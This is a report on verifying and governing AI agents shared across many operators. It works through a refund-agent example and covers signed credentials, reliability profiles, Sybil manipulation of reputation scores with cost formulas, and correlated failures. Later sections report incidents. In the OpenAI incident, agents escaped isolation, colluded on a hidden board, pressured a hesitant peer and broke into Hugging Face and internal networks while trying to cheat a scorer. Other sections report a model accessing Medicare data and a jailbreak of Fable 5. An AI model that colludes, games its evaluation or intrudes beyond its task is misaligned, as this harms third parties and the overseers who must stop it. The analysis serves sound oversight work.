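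Firms that belong to the same marketplace could agree on a standard form and a duty to report failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls such an arrangement federated governance, as distinct from singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, and open environments, which have no central authority. The further a firm moves from singular governance, the fewer of the necessary controls it can apply by itself.

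### Signed references

A reference that travels by email can be forged or altered. Digital signatures prevent this, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe a scheme that uses them for agents. Four parties take part. The controller sets up the agent's identity, the issuer vouches for a claim about the agent, the holder is the agent itself, and the verifier is whoever wants to check. For the refund agent, the process could run as follows:

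1. The supplier, as controller, creates the agent's cryptographic keys and registers an identifier for it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs.
2. The agent asks the retailer, as issuer, to confirm that it paid 1,000 small refunds and that nobody found one wrong.
3. The retailer checks the claim and signs it. The signed claim is called a verifiable credential.
4. The furniture shop, as verifier, sends the agent a random number that it has never used before.
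5. The agent returns the credential together with that number, and signs the whole message with its own key.
6. The shop checks both signatures, the number, the expiry date, whether the credential is about this agent, and whether the retailer is on its list of trusted issuers.

The random number stops someone from replaying an old message, and the agent's signature makes a stolen credential useless without the key. Xu and colleagues add a test of the agent's current condition. The verifier might ask it to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a checksum. This shows that the agent is running and its tools respond, but not that it can recognise a forged receipt.

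A signature also doesn't show that the claim is true. The security proof for AgentDID assumes that the issuer does its job correctly, so if the retailer signs a false reference, every check still succeeds. The shop learns who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. That is of some use because the retailer can't later deny what it signed, but this may also make a cautious retailer sign less.

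A true claim can also be irrelevant to the job an agent would do. The sample credential in *AgentDID* gives an agent's score on a general benchmark, 0.785 out of 1, with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report. A shop would learn very little from this credential about how the agent handles refunds.

In tests on an Ethereum test network, the steps took seconds and the fees came to less than a dollar, so the technology itself is not much of a burden for honest newcomers. The list of trusted issuers is harder for them. If a new supplier's only customer is an unknown firm that isn't on the list, the supplier may find that no shop accepts its reference, even though the signature is valid.

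### Certificates from an outside assessor

An independent assessor has less reason to flatter the supplier than a customer who receives a discount, although someone still has to pay the assessor. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may work, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The refund agent might be certified for the "approver" level, at which it works alone but asks for sign-off on consequential steps. The furniture shop would learn how much freedom the assessor considers acceptable, but not how often the agent makes mistakes.

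Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a fuller document. Their working draft comes partly from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, credentials and settings in a particular company. It records four things:

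- how independently the agent works,
- where and for what purpose it works,
- which kinds of action it may and may not take,
- which controls contain it.

The profile must also list open findings, exclusions, an expiry date and the changes that would void it. Each important entry has a source label, so readers can tell a measurement from a statement that a manager has merely signed. The company can't issue a profile for an agent that fails a required safety test, however good its average result.

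| Level | Who tests the agent | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Nobody; the company compiles its documents and settings | This is what it believes it is running |
| 2, validated | The company | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor | The same, on an outsider's evidence |

The overall level is the lowest of the levels for the four parts:

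L = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an assessor has verified three parts and the company has only asserted the fourth, the whole profile is at level 1. This prevents a supplier from advertising an agent as "verified" when nobody has tested the part that matters. A separate label marks results from a shared test environment with hidden tasks. These results allow comparison between companies but add no evidence about an agent's everyday work.

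The treatment of supervision is particularly useful because it can reveal weak oversight that a retailer's friendly reference would be unlikely to mention. If a bank reports that a person approves every important action, Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted errors. If the logs show that reviewers approve proposals reflexively, the profile must classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest.

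A bank that follows the proposal would still have to ask how many real cases are behind a result, and whether the supplier paid the company that issues the profile. Both items are in the retailer's table, but the proposal's minimum contents don't expressly include them. The furniture shop couldn't adopt the retailer's profile as its own, because its tools, staff and refunds differ. It could use the profile as evidence and then test what is different.

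Independent assessment costs more than self-assessment, and a small supplier has fewer sales to spread the cost over. Shared platforms could reduce this cost. Under the proposal, an assessor can verify a platform's controls once, and the company can then create cheap level 1 profiles for the agents built on it. If the platform's claim fails, all those profiles become void.

### Public scores

The furniture shop could also look for a public reputation score, which needs no referee or assessor. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. So even an agent with an excellent and accurate score could fall short of the shop's threshold for refunding $2,000 sofas.

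The largest experiment with such scores is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and defines three registries. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can sell. A reputation registry stores customers' feedback. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but by mid-May nobody had put one into service on the main networks.

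In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry up to May 13 in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains. They also retrieved the files the entries linked to and records of the fees users paid and of payments to the agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
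| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Sybils are identities that one party creates to look like many parties. A new blockchain wallet needs money for fees before it can post a review, so the researchers looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the address that first sent it money. They followed those payments back to their origin and grouped wallets with a common origin, including across blockchains. If A first funded B and B first funded C, all the reviews by B and C belong to one group.

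A shared origin is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove it, because a platform may set up wallets for customers who have never met. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot similarly registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Some of the flagged reviewers may therefore be genuine.

Other findings support the same conclusion without relying on the funding test. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the feedback came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind agents there usually accept. Some of the rest may have used free services, but it seems unlikely that most were customers. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

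The flagged reviews raised the scores of Ethereum agents that also had unflagged reviews by a median of 11 points, but lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain by about 9. Xiong and colleagues found that the largest groups moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated mass reviewing than a campaign for any one supplier. They didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

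### What the average measures

The ERC-8004 scores would be hard to interpret even if every reviewer were honest. The registry accepts almost any number, and reviewers choose their own labels. Some rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 of the records with values above 100 were revenue figures, so an agent that reported $1,600 in sales could have that number averaged in with its ratings.

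The lack of limits also lets one reviewer set an agent's average to almost anything. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single further rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − n × m

moves the mean to τ. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still add several top ratings. To reach a target τ below 100, it needs

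k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings and a mean of 80 reaches a mean of 90 with four more ratings of 100. For the median agent on each blockchain, one more rating was enough. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in traceable payments. Both amounts are small, but the payments the attack could influence were still 259 times its cost.

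The standard's specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on outside services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such rating system existed yet, so the furniture shop has to judge thousands of anonymous wallets itself.

They recommend that the registry adopt a standard test for whether an agent is active and hide inactive agents from searches. They also recommend giving each label a fixed unit and range, replacing the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and limiting how much any reviewer can contribute. These changes would make the scores easier to read, but the median alone offers little protection against manipulation while reviews are almost free. Agents on Base have 4.3 reviews on average, so an attacker could outnumber a typical agent's existing reviews by adding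 five, for about 1.4 cents.

### Making fake endorsements harder

The other recommendations are about who may post a review and what it costs. One is to limit influence per responsible party instead of per wallet. A company would prove its identity once, and the registry would count all its wallets as a single reviewer. Where nobody has proved an identity, the registry could treat wallets first funded by the same source as one party. The registry would also extend the ban on reviewing one's own agent to every wallet the owner has funded, because an owner can currently avoid the ban by opening a new wallet.

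Identity checks take newcomers' time and money and require them to give up anonymity. Grouping wallets by funder avoids placing these burdens on them directly, but honest customers of one platform would share a single vote, and an attacker could evade the grouping by funding each wallet from a different source.

A registry can also require proof of purchase. The reviewer submits a payment's reference number, and the registry checks that the reviewer paid this agent and that nobody has used the payment for a review before. This excludes people who have never been customers, but a supplier can still buy from itself. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin* that an attacker who sends money between its own wallets loses only the fee. At the average fee they use, 1.7 cents, a thousand fake purchases cost $17. Giving larger payments more weight doesn't solve this, because the attacker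 can send the same $5,000 between its wallets many times.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the review. That would raise the cost of lying, but somebody would have to decide the disputes, and honest customers may stop leaving reviews if each one ties up money. Requiring a transaction for each review would also leave newcomers with no reviews until their first sale, since free trials, the usual way to get started, wouldn't count.

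### Following the money from known suppliers

A reader can also count only the endorsements that reach it through parties it already deals with. The furniture shop might start with the services it has paid for, see who else pays for them, and then see what those customers buy.

Suppose the shop has paid $30 to an address-checking service and $20 to a translation service. Two other firms use the same services and have both paid the supplier of the refund agent.

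| Route from the shop to the supplier | Shop's payments to the service | Other firm's payments to the service | Other firm's payments to the supplier | Amount that fits through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the address checker and firm A | $30 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Through the translation service and firm B | $20 | $10 | $60 | $10 |

Each payment works like a pipe whose width is the number of dollars paid. The narrowest pipe on a route limits the flow along that route, and the maximum flow is the most that can flow through all the routes together. Here the maximum flow is $35, which becomes the supplier's rating for this shop.

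Suppose a dishonest supplier creates 1,000 fake firms that each pay it $1,000. Its rating is still zero, because no route leads from the shop to those firms. To create a route, the fake firms have to buy from the address checker or the translation service, and they don't get that money back. They must spend at least $36 there to raise the dishonest supplier's rating to $36, which would put it ahead of the honest supplier. However much they spend, the rating can't exceed $50, the total the shop has spent with the two services.

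Ramji and colleagues at the stablecoin company Circle prove both limits for this basic rating. But when a shop's own payments are the narrowest pipes, many candidates get the same rating. Such ties affected 78 per cent of the buyers in their tests. They therefore also tried an amplified version, which widens the shop's pipe to a service according to how many of that service's other customers have paid the candidate. The second limit doesn't apply to this version, but an attacker still can't get a rating higher than the amount it spends with the shop's known suppliers.

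They tested the ratings on payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of requesting it. Their data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, over the 157 days to August 26, 2026. The median payment was one cent. The test used the 90 days of payments up to June 21 and looked at 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had never used before. A rating did well if it had ranked that provider first. They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

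| Rating | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers in the whole market | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a supplier with the reader | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Basic maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The standard similarity rule counts buyers who share a supplier with the reader, like a shop's list of what similar customers bought. The amplified rating predicts about as well and is 23 times more expensive to manipulate than this rule. That advantage falls to 11 to 12 times for a place in the top 5, 10 or 25. Taking first place with all 813 buyers would cost the attacker 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent.

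An attacker can choose its victims, however. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list cost only $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. This is far more than the $1.86 under the similarity rule, but the manipulation could still be profitable if the attacker expected to win more than $291 from that buyer.

The proof also assumes that the attacker runs none of the services the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the provider the attacker is promoting. So it doesn't cover a supplier that serves customers well for a year before cheating them. This is the patient party from the earlier discussion of low stakes, and neither tracing payments nor checking its record would expose it.

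A payment is also weak evidence of satisfaction, since an x402 buyer pays when it makes the request. Repeat business is stronger evidence, but 51.1 per cent of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Ramji and colleagues counted the separate days on which a buyer had paid, which would require an attacker to spend time as well as money. With this count, the amplified rating ranked the right provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers.

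Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage, whether they are providers or buyers. A new provider has no rating for a buyer until someone who shares a supplier with that buyer has paid the provider. If buyers follow the ratings, that first sale may take a while. A new buyer has no known suppliers, so it gets no ratings of providers and may have to start with someone else's approved list.

### From a rating to a limit on payments

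A high rating can still lead a buyer to risk too much. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the flow of trust between agents to set a payment limit, which a program on the blockchain enforces. Each link between two agents has a capacity, the amount that one trusts the other with. A payment goes ahead only if the routes from buyer to provider have enough unused capacity to cover it.

In one of their examples, two links of 10 units each connect the honest agents to a dishonest one. The dishonest agent can create any number of Sybils and claim that they trust each other with thousands, but honest agents never have more than 20 units at risk at once. The program reserves capacity while a payment is unresolved, so that two buyers can't rely on the same trust at the same time. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

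- **Positive:** the reserved capacity becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the provider grows by the amount of the payment.
- **Negative:** the capacity used for the payment is gone for good.
- **Neutral, or none before the deadline:** the capacity becomes available again, but no new trust forms.

In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, whereas it grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that extend trust in proportion to positive reviews. This result follows almost directly from how the comparison was set up, so it mainly confirms that the program implements the mathematics correctly.

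The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, not to total losses. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and the provider can use it to cheat someone else. Dishonest buyers can also pay through honest agents and then file false complaints that use up those agents' capacity. With routes of at most ten links, they can destroy up to nine dollars of trust among honest agents for every dollar they have paid to honest agents.

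The scheme also blocks many honest payments while a market is small. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. Between 13 and 50 per cent went through, depending on the limits on the length and number of routes, and 44 per cent couldn't have gone through under any settings. In larger, denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded when the program allowed several long routes. A common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents to process at Ethereum's prices, many times the one-cent median in the x402 data.

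A new provider can buy its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount it wants buyers to be able to risk. If the fee is $50, a thief who steals $50 once gains nothing, but an honest newcomer also pays $50 before its first sale. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers are also worse off because others are dishonest, but their dues go to established players.

The furniture shop risks less on its payment to the supplier than on the refunds. It might pay $1,000 a month for the refund agent and let the agent pay out $20,000 a day. AgentValve would limit how much of the monthly fee is at risk, but the shop would still need the cap in its own payment system to limit the refunds.

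## Many copies of one agent under many operators

The furniture shop would be one of many customers running the same refund agent. Suppose 50 shops run one version of it, each has let it pay 200 small refunds, and none has found a mistake. Together they have 10,000 refunds with no known mistakes, far more than one shop could collect in a short trial. But the copies share any defect, so a fault that costs one shop money can cost the other 49 money too.

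### What a pooled record is worth

By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean refunds would put the error rate below 0.03 per cent. That treats every refund as separate evidence, but refunds from one shop tend to resemble each other because they involve the same products and the same return policy. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering. If n cases come in clusters of m, and r is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster, then

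effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The divisor is known as the design effect. If r is 0, every refund counts in full. If r is 1, each shop counts as a single case, however many refunds its agent has paid. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 50 shops have

10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.05) = 10,000 / 10.95 ≈ 913

effective cases, so about nine-tenths of the evidence is gone.

| Shops | Clean refunds per shop | Total | Effective cases | Upper limit on the average error rate |
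|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 913 | 0.33% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 991 | 0.30% |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 5,128 | 0.06% |

Ten times as many refunds from the same 50 shops add almost nothing, because 50 shops can never provide more than 50/0.05 = 1,000 effective cases. Spreading the same 10,000 refunds over more shops helps much more.

The limits in the last column are approximate, but an example shows where 0.33 per cent comes from. Suppose the agent works perfectly in most shops but gets one refund in 20 wrong in a few, perhaps because it misreads their price lists. The correlation is then about 0.05. A proper check of 200 refunds at one of these bad shops would almost certainly find a mistake. But even if 50 shops are clean, up to 5.8 per cent of all shops could still be bad, the same limit that 50 clean refunds would put on an error rate.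 Since bad shops get one refund in 20 wrong, the overall error rate could be 0.29 per cent, close to the limit in the table.

At the 51st shop, though, the agent will either work or fail once in 20 refunds, whatever its average error rate. The shop can find out which with the same 59-refund check that a retailer might run after an update. The pooled record therefore allows a much shorter trial, but the shop still needs one.

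The shops also have to choose r, and they can't estimate it from a record without mistakes. With r at 0.01, the 10,000 refunds count as 3,344, and with r at 0.2, they count as 245. A supplier that wants to advertise a pooled record has a reason to prefer the lower value.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the shops as independent, although they all run the same version. Some defects appear only under conditions that no shop has met. If the agent miscounts return periods that include February 29, it will still handle every October refund correctly in all 50 shops. The 10,000 clean refunds then give no evidence about that defect, and more October refunds wouldn't either.

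Fraud makes this worse. Suppose the agent approves any claim with a certain kind of altered receipt, which turns up by chance in one refund in 50,000. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 refunds included one. Once a thief discovers the weakness and tells others, such receipts stop being rare, and thieves can use them against every shop on the same day.

Pooling does help find defects sooner. If a defect affects one refund in 10,000, a shop that issues 400 refunds a night will encounter it about once in 25 nights. Fifty such shops together will encounter it about twice a night. The first shop to notice can protect the others if it recognises that the agent made the mistake and tells them.

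### Limits that add up

Suppose 300 shops run the agent, and each shop's payment system limits it to $2,000 a day. Each owner has accepted a possible loss of $2,000 a day. Together, the owners have accepted a possible loss of 300 × $2,000 = $600,000 a day from one shared defect, though none of them sees that total.

A shared defect can leave the average loss unchanged. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong on any day and paying out its full limit, the shops lose $6,000 a day on average. If the faults are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed $20,000 in one day. If all the copies go wrong together, the shops lose $600,000 on about one day in 100 and nothing on the others. A single shop faces the same odds either way, so it has no reason to ask whether the faults are independent. The difference matters to anyone who has to cover all the losses, such as an insurer or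 a supplier that has promised refunds.

Several parties could watch the total, but each sees only part of it. The supplier knows which shops run its agent but may not know how much they pay out. A developer that hosts the model receives requests from every shop but may not learn which refunds went through, and it receives nothing from copies running on a customer's own computers. A payment firm sees the money but can't tell which refunds came from the agent unless the shops label them, and the shops may use several payment firms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies who can act on each risk it covers and describes the gap where no existing party can. A limit across many operators appears to fall into such a gap unless a supplier writes one into its contracts.

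Monitoring total refunds across shops is useful even without a cap. If a defect raises each shop's daily refunds from the usual $500 to $750, it looks like a busy day to each owner. But a rise from $150,000 to $225,000 across 300 unrelated shops is unlikely to be a coincidence, and an alarm at $200,000 would catch it. A hard cap at that level would be a mistake, because returns after a holiday sale, or a runaway agent at one shop, could use it up and block honest refunds everywhere. It is sensible to combine a firm limit for each shop with an alarm on the total.

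The supplier can also update the copies in stages. If ten shops receive a new version first, a defect can cost at most $20,000 a day while they monitor the update. Those ten carry the risk for the other 290, so the supplier might offer them a discount or agree to cover their losses.

Using different models reduces the danger only if the operators don't share another point of failure. Test breaches at Meta and Google in 2026 involved the same outside evaluator, although the two companies develop their own models. That alone doesn't prove the evaluator caused either breach, but a mistake in how an evaluator sets up its tests could affect every developer that hires it. Similarly, an error in one receipt reader could affect all 300 shops that rely on it, even if their agents run on five different models.

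### Copies that acted together

The copies discussed so far failed separately for the same reason. In July 2026, copies of an OpenAI model also worked together. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and many of those then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

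Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

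Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They could already produce the answers but believed that the test's scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Hundreds of copies had spent days acting on the same wrong belief without improving their scores.

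The agents also influenced one another directly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

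During the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. That rate can't be generalised to all copies, because the agents on the board were a small fraction of those launched and were usually there because they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. But it does show that using more copies adds little protection. An operator that uses five copies to check a sixth can't rely on at least one of them objecting if all six run the same model and can read each other's messages.

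The incident also suggests that adding up the limits on each agent can underestimate the harm a group could do, because agents can share discoveries and divide the work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached results that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others.

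The investigators say that their findings probably still contain errors. They had six days on site and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI was both developer and operator, and had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The incident does not show that copies under separate operators have organised themselves in this way. However, separate operators' agents do sometimes use the same outside systems, and these agents needed only a shared system to find each other.

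### Who can stop what

When a shared defect appears, no single party can stop everything.

| Party | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a shop | Its own copies and the tokens it has issued | Copies in other shops |
| Developer | A model it hosts, for one customer or all of them | Copies that run from downloaded weights |
| Owner of the resource, such as a payment firm | Any request to its own system | Whatever the agent does elsewhere |

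Hugging Face owned the resource in the July attack, and it acted first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. But cancelling the credentials couldn't stop the agents, and from July 13 to 19 agents went on to attack OpenAI's own internal networks. Only OpenAI could shut them down, and it began doing so on July 19, after a security alert.

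Companies can automate part of this with the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation for passing security warnings between organisations. It was designed mainly for people's accounts and logins. Applied to the refund agent, it might work like this:

1. The supplier, as transmitter, sets up a stream of messages to each shop and payment firm, the receivers. They agree on which kinds of events the stream will carry.
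2. A shop reports that the agent has accepted an altered receipt, and the supplier confirms the defect.
3. The supplier sends every receiver a signed message that identifies the affected accounts or credentials and describes what has happened to them.
4. Each receiver checks the signature and applies its own policy. A payment firm might reject the agent's tokens, while a shop might go back to having employees approve every refund.

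The message is only a warning, so a receiver can ignore it. The standard event types include cancelled sessions, changed credentials and disabled accounts. The companies would have to agree on their own event type to report a defective version of an agent.

A message that the supplier sends directly can arrive within seconds. If the receiver checks for messages only every ten minutes, the message can take up to ten minutes longer. Both delays are short compared with the time people take to discover a problem. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, but OpenAI didn't recognize the connection until July 20, nine days later, so faster delivery would have made almost no difference.

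### When a stop is a false alarm

Stopping 300 copies because of a false alarm is expensive. Suppose each shop has to pay $300 a day for employees to approve refunds by hand, which comes to $90,000 for all of them. If a real defect would cost the full $600,000 a day, the stop is worthwhile when the probability that the defect is real exceeds

90,000 / 600,000 = 15 per cent

A supplier should therefore send a warning well before it is sure of a fault. It may still hesitate, because 300 customers will complain to it after a false alarm, while the shops bear the loss if it waits. The right response also depends on the agent's work. An agent that schedules hospital staff may be harder to replace on short notice, so stopping it suddenly could do more harm than a moderate fault.

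A signal can cause less disruption if it demotes the agent instead of shutting it down. Shops could agree in advance that a warning returns every copy to stage 1, where it only drafts refunds, for 24 hours, or longer if the supplier confirms the problem. A false warning from an attacker would then cause a day of extra work rather than an indefinite stop. The shops would need to keep enough trained employees to do that work. A shop that has let its refund staff go may find the demotion as disruptive as a shutdown.

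### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to stop every copy of two models at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for every customer that day.

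The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so American users lost access too. The same problem arises when several agents share one key and can't be told apart.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and the order gave no details of the government's concern. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, raises the possibility that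 the order had more to do with the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic than with foreign use of AI.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Operators had gone nearly three weeks without the model, but the effect on them was limited. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that the model had been live for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The concern was mainly about what a future cut-off could do. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously.

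Gartner, a research and advisory firm, advises companies not to rely on automatic fallback to another Anthropic model, but to decide for each job which replacement is acceptable and to pause work that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. Staged permissions are another reason to avoid automatic fallback. If the refund agent's model becomes unavailable and its software switches to another one, the permission to pay $5,000 refunds passes to a model with no track record in that shop. It is safer to start the replacement at stage 1, or at the stage it has already reached in the shop's own trials. A shop that wants to keep working through a suspension therefore has to test a second model in advance.

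The model that returned on July 1 also came with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A shop that had tested the agent in June would get a slightly different one in July, and some of its requests might go to an older model it had never tested for the job.

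### Notice that came late

In the Fable 5 case everyone knew about the withdrawal at once, but OpenAI and the Australian government both learned late of an incident involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public Medicare statistics during an evaluation on June 18. OpenAI learned of it in August, when it was reviewing other incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the government on September 10, in an email to a publicly available address.

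That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records, but the delay was still harmful because until September 10 the agency that runs Medicare's systems had no reason to close the gap or check whether anyone else had used it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

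Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had been much quicker with Hugging Face. It found the connection on July 20, notified the company, and disclosed its role publicly the next day. But Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and had already announced it on July 16. The organisation that waited longest for a notice needed it most, because it had detected nothing itself.

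### Sharing reports of incidents

OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates, and it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Direct notices let victims protect themselves, but they don't necessarily reach other operators that run the same model, or other organisations whose systems have the same weakness.

A report to a government could reach them if the government passes it on. In October, Australia was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a rule. A legal duty makes companies less tempted to wait until the facts look better. But companies that fear a penalty may report every oddity and leave officials to find the serious incidents.

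Anthropic's proposal after the Fable 5 suspension addresses that sorting. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. The scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also promises to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The proposal would help with a case like the Amazon report, where the company and the government apparently disagreed about how serious the finding was. But the scale covers misuse by people and has no score for harm that agents do without being asked, as they did at Hugging Face and Medicare.

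METR wants independent researchers to investigate such cases. According to The Decoder, the researchers would establish which models were involved and what safeguards were active, then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that researchers could run a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner.

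The Hugging Face investigation was a narrower one of this kind. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on its terms on July 29, and the report came out on August 26, which is fast for an incident of that size but too slow to warn anyone while the incident was happening. The terms excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which was an important omission because OpenAI's agents had entered the Medicare system in June.

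These proposals suit different stages of an incident, and operators could use all of them. A shop needs to know within hours which version is affected and what to switch off, even if the cause is still unclear. The developer and the regulator need to know the cause but can wait longer for it. The first warning can leave out how to trigger the defect to make it less useful to thieves, but a shop then has to take the supplier's word that the problem is real.

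The threshold for reporting also matters when many operators share one agent. Suppose the law requires a company to report any loss above $10,000 in a day. With a limit of $2,000 each, none of the 300 shops would ever have to report, even on the day when they lost $600,000 between them. A rule for shared agents would have to count incidents by agent version, including small losses, and someone would have to collect every shop's reports and add them up.
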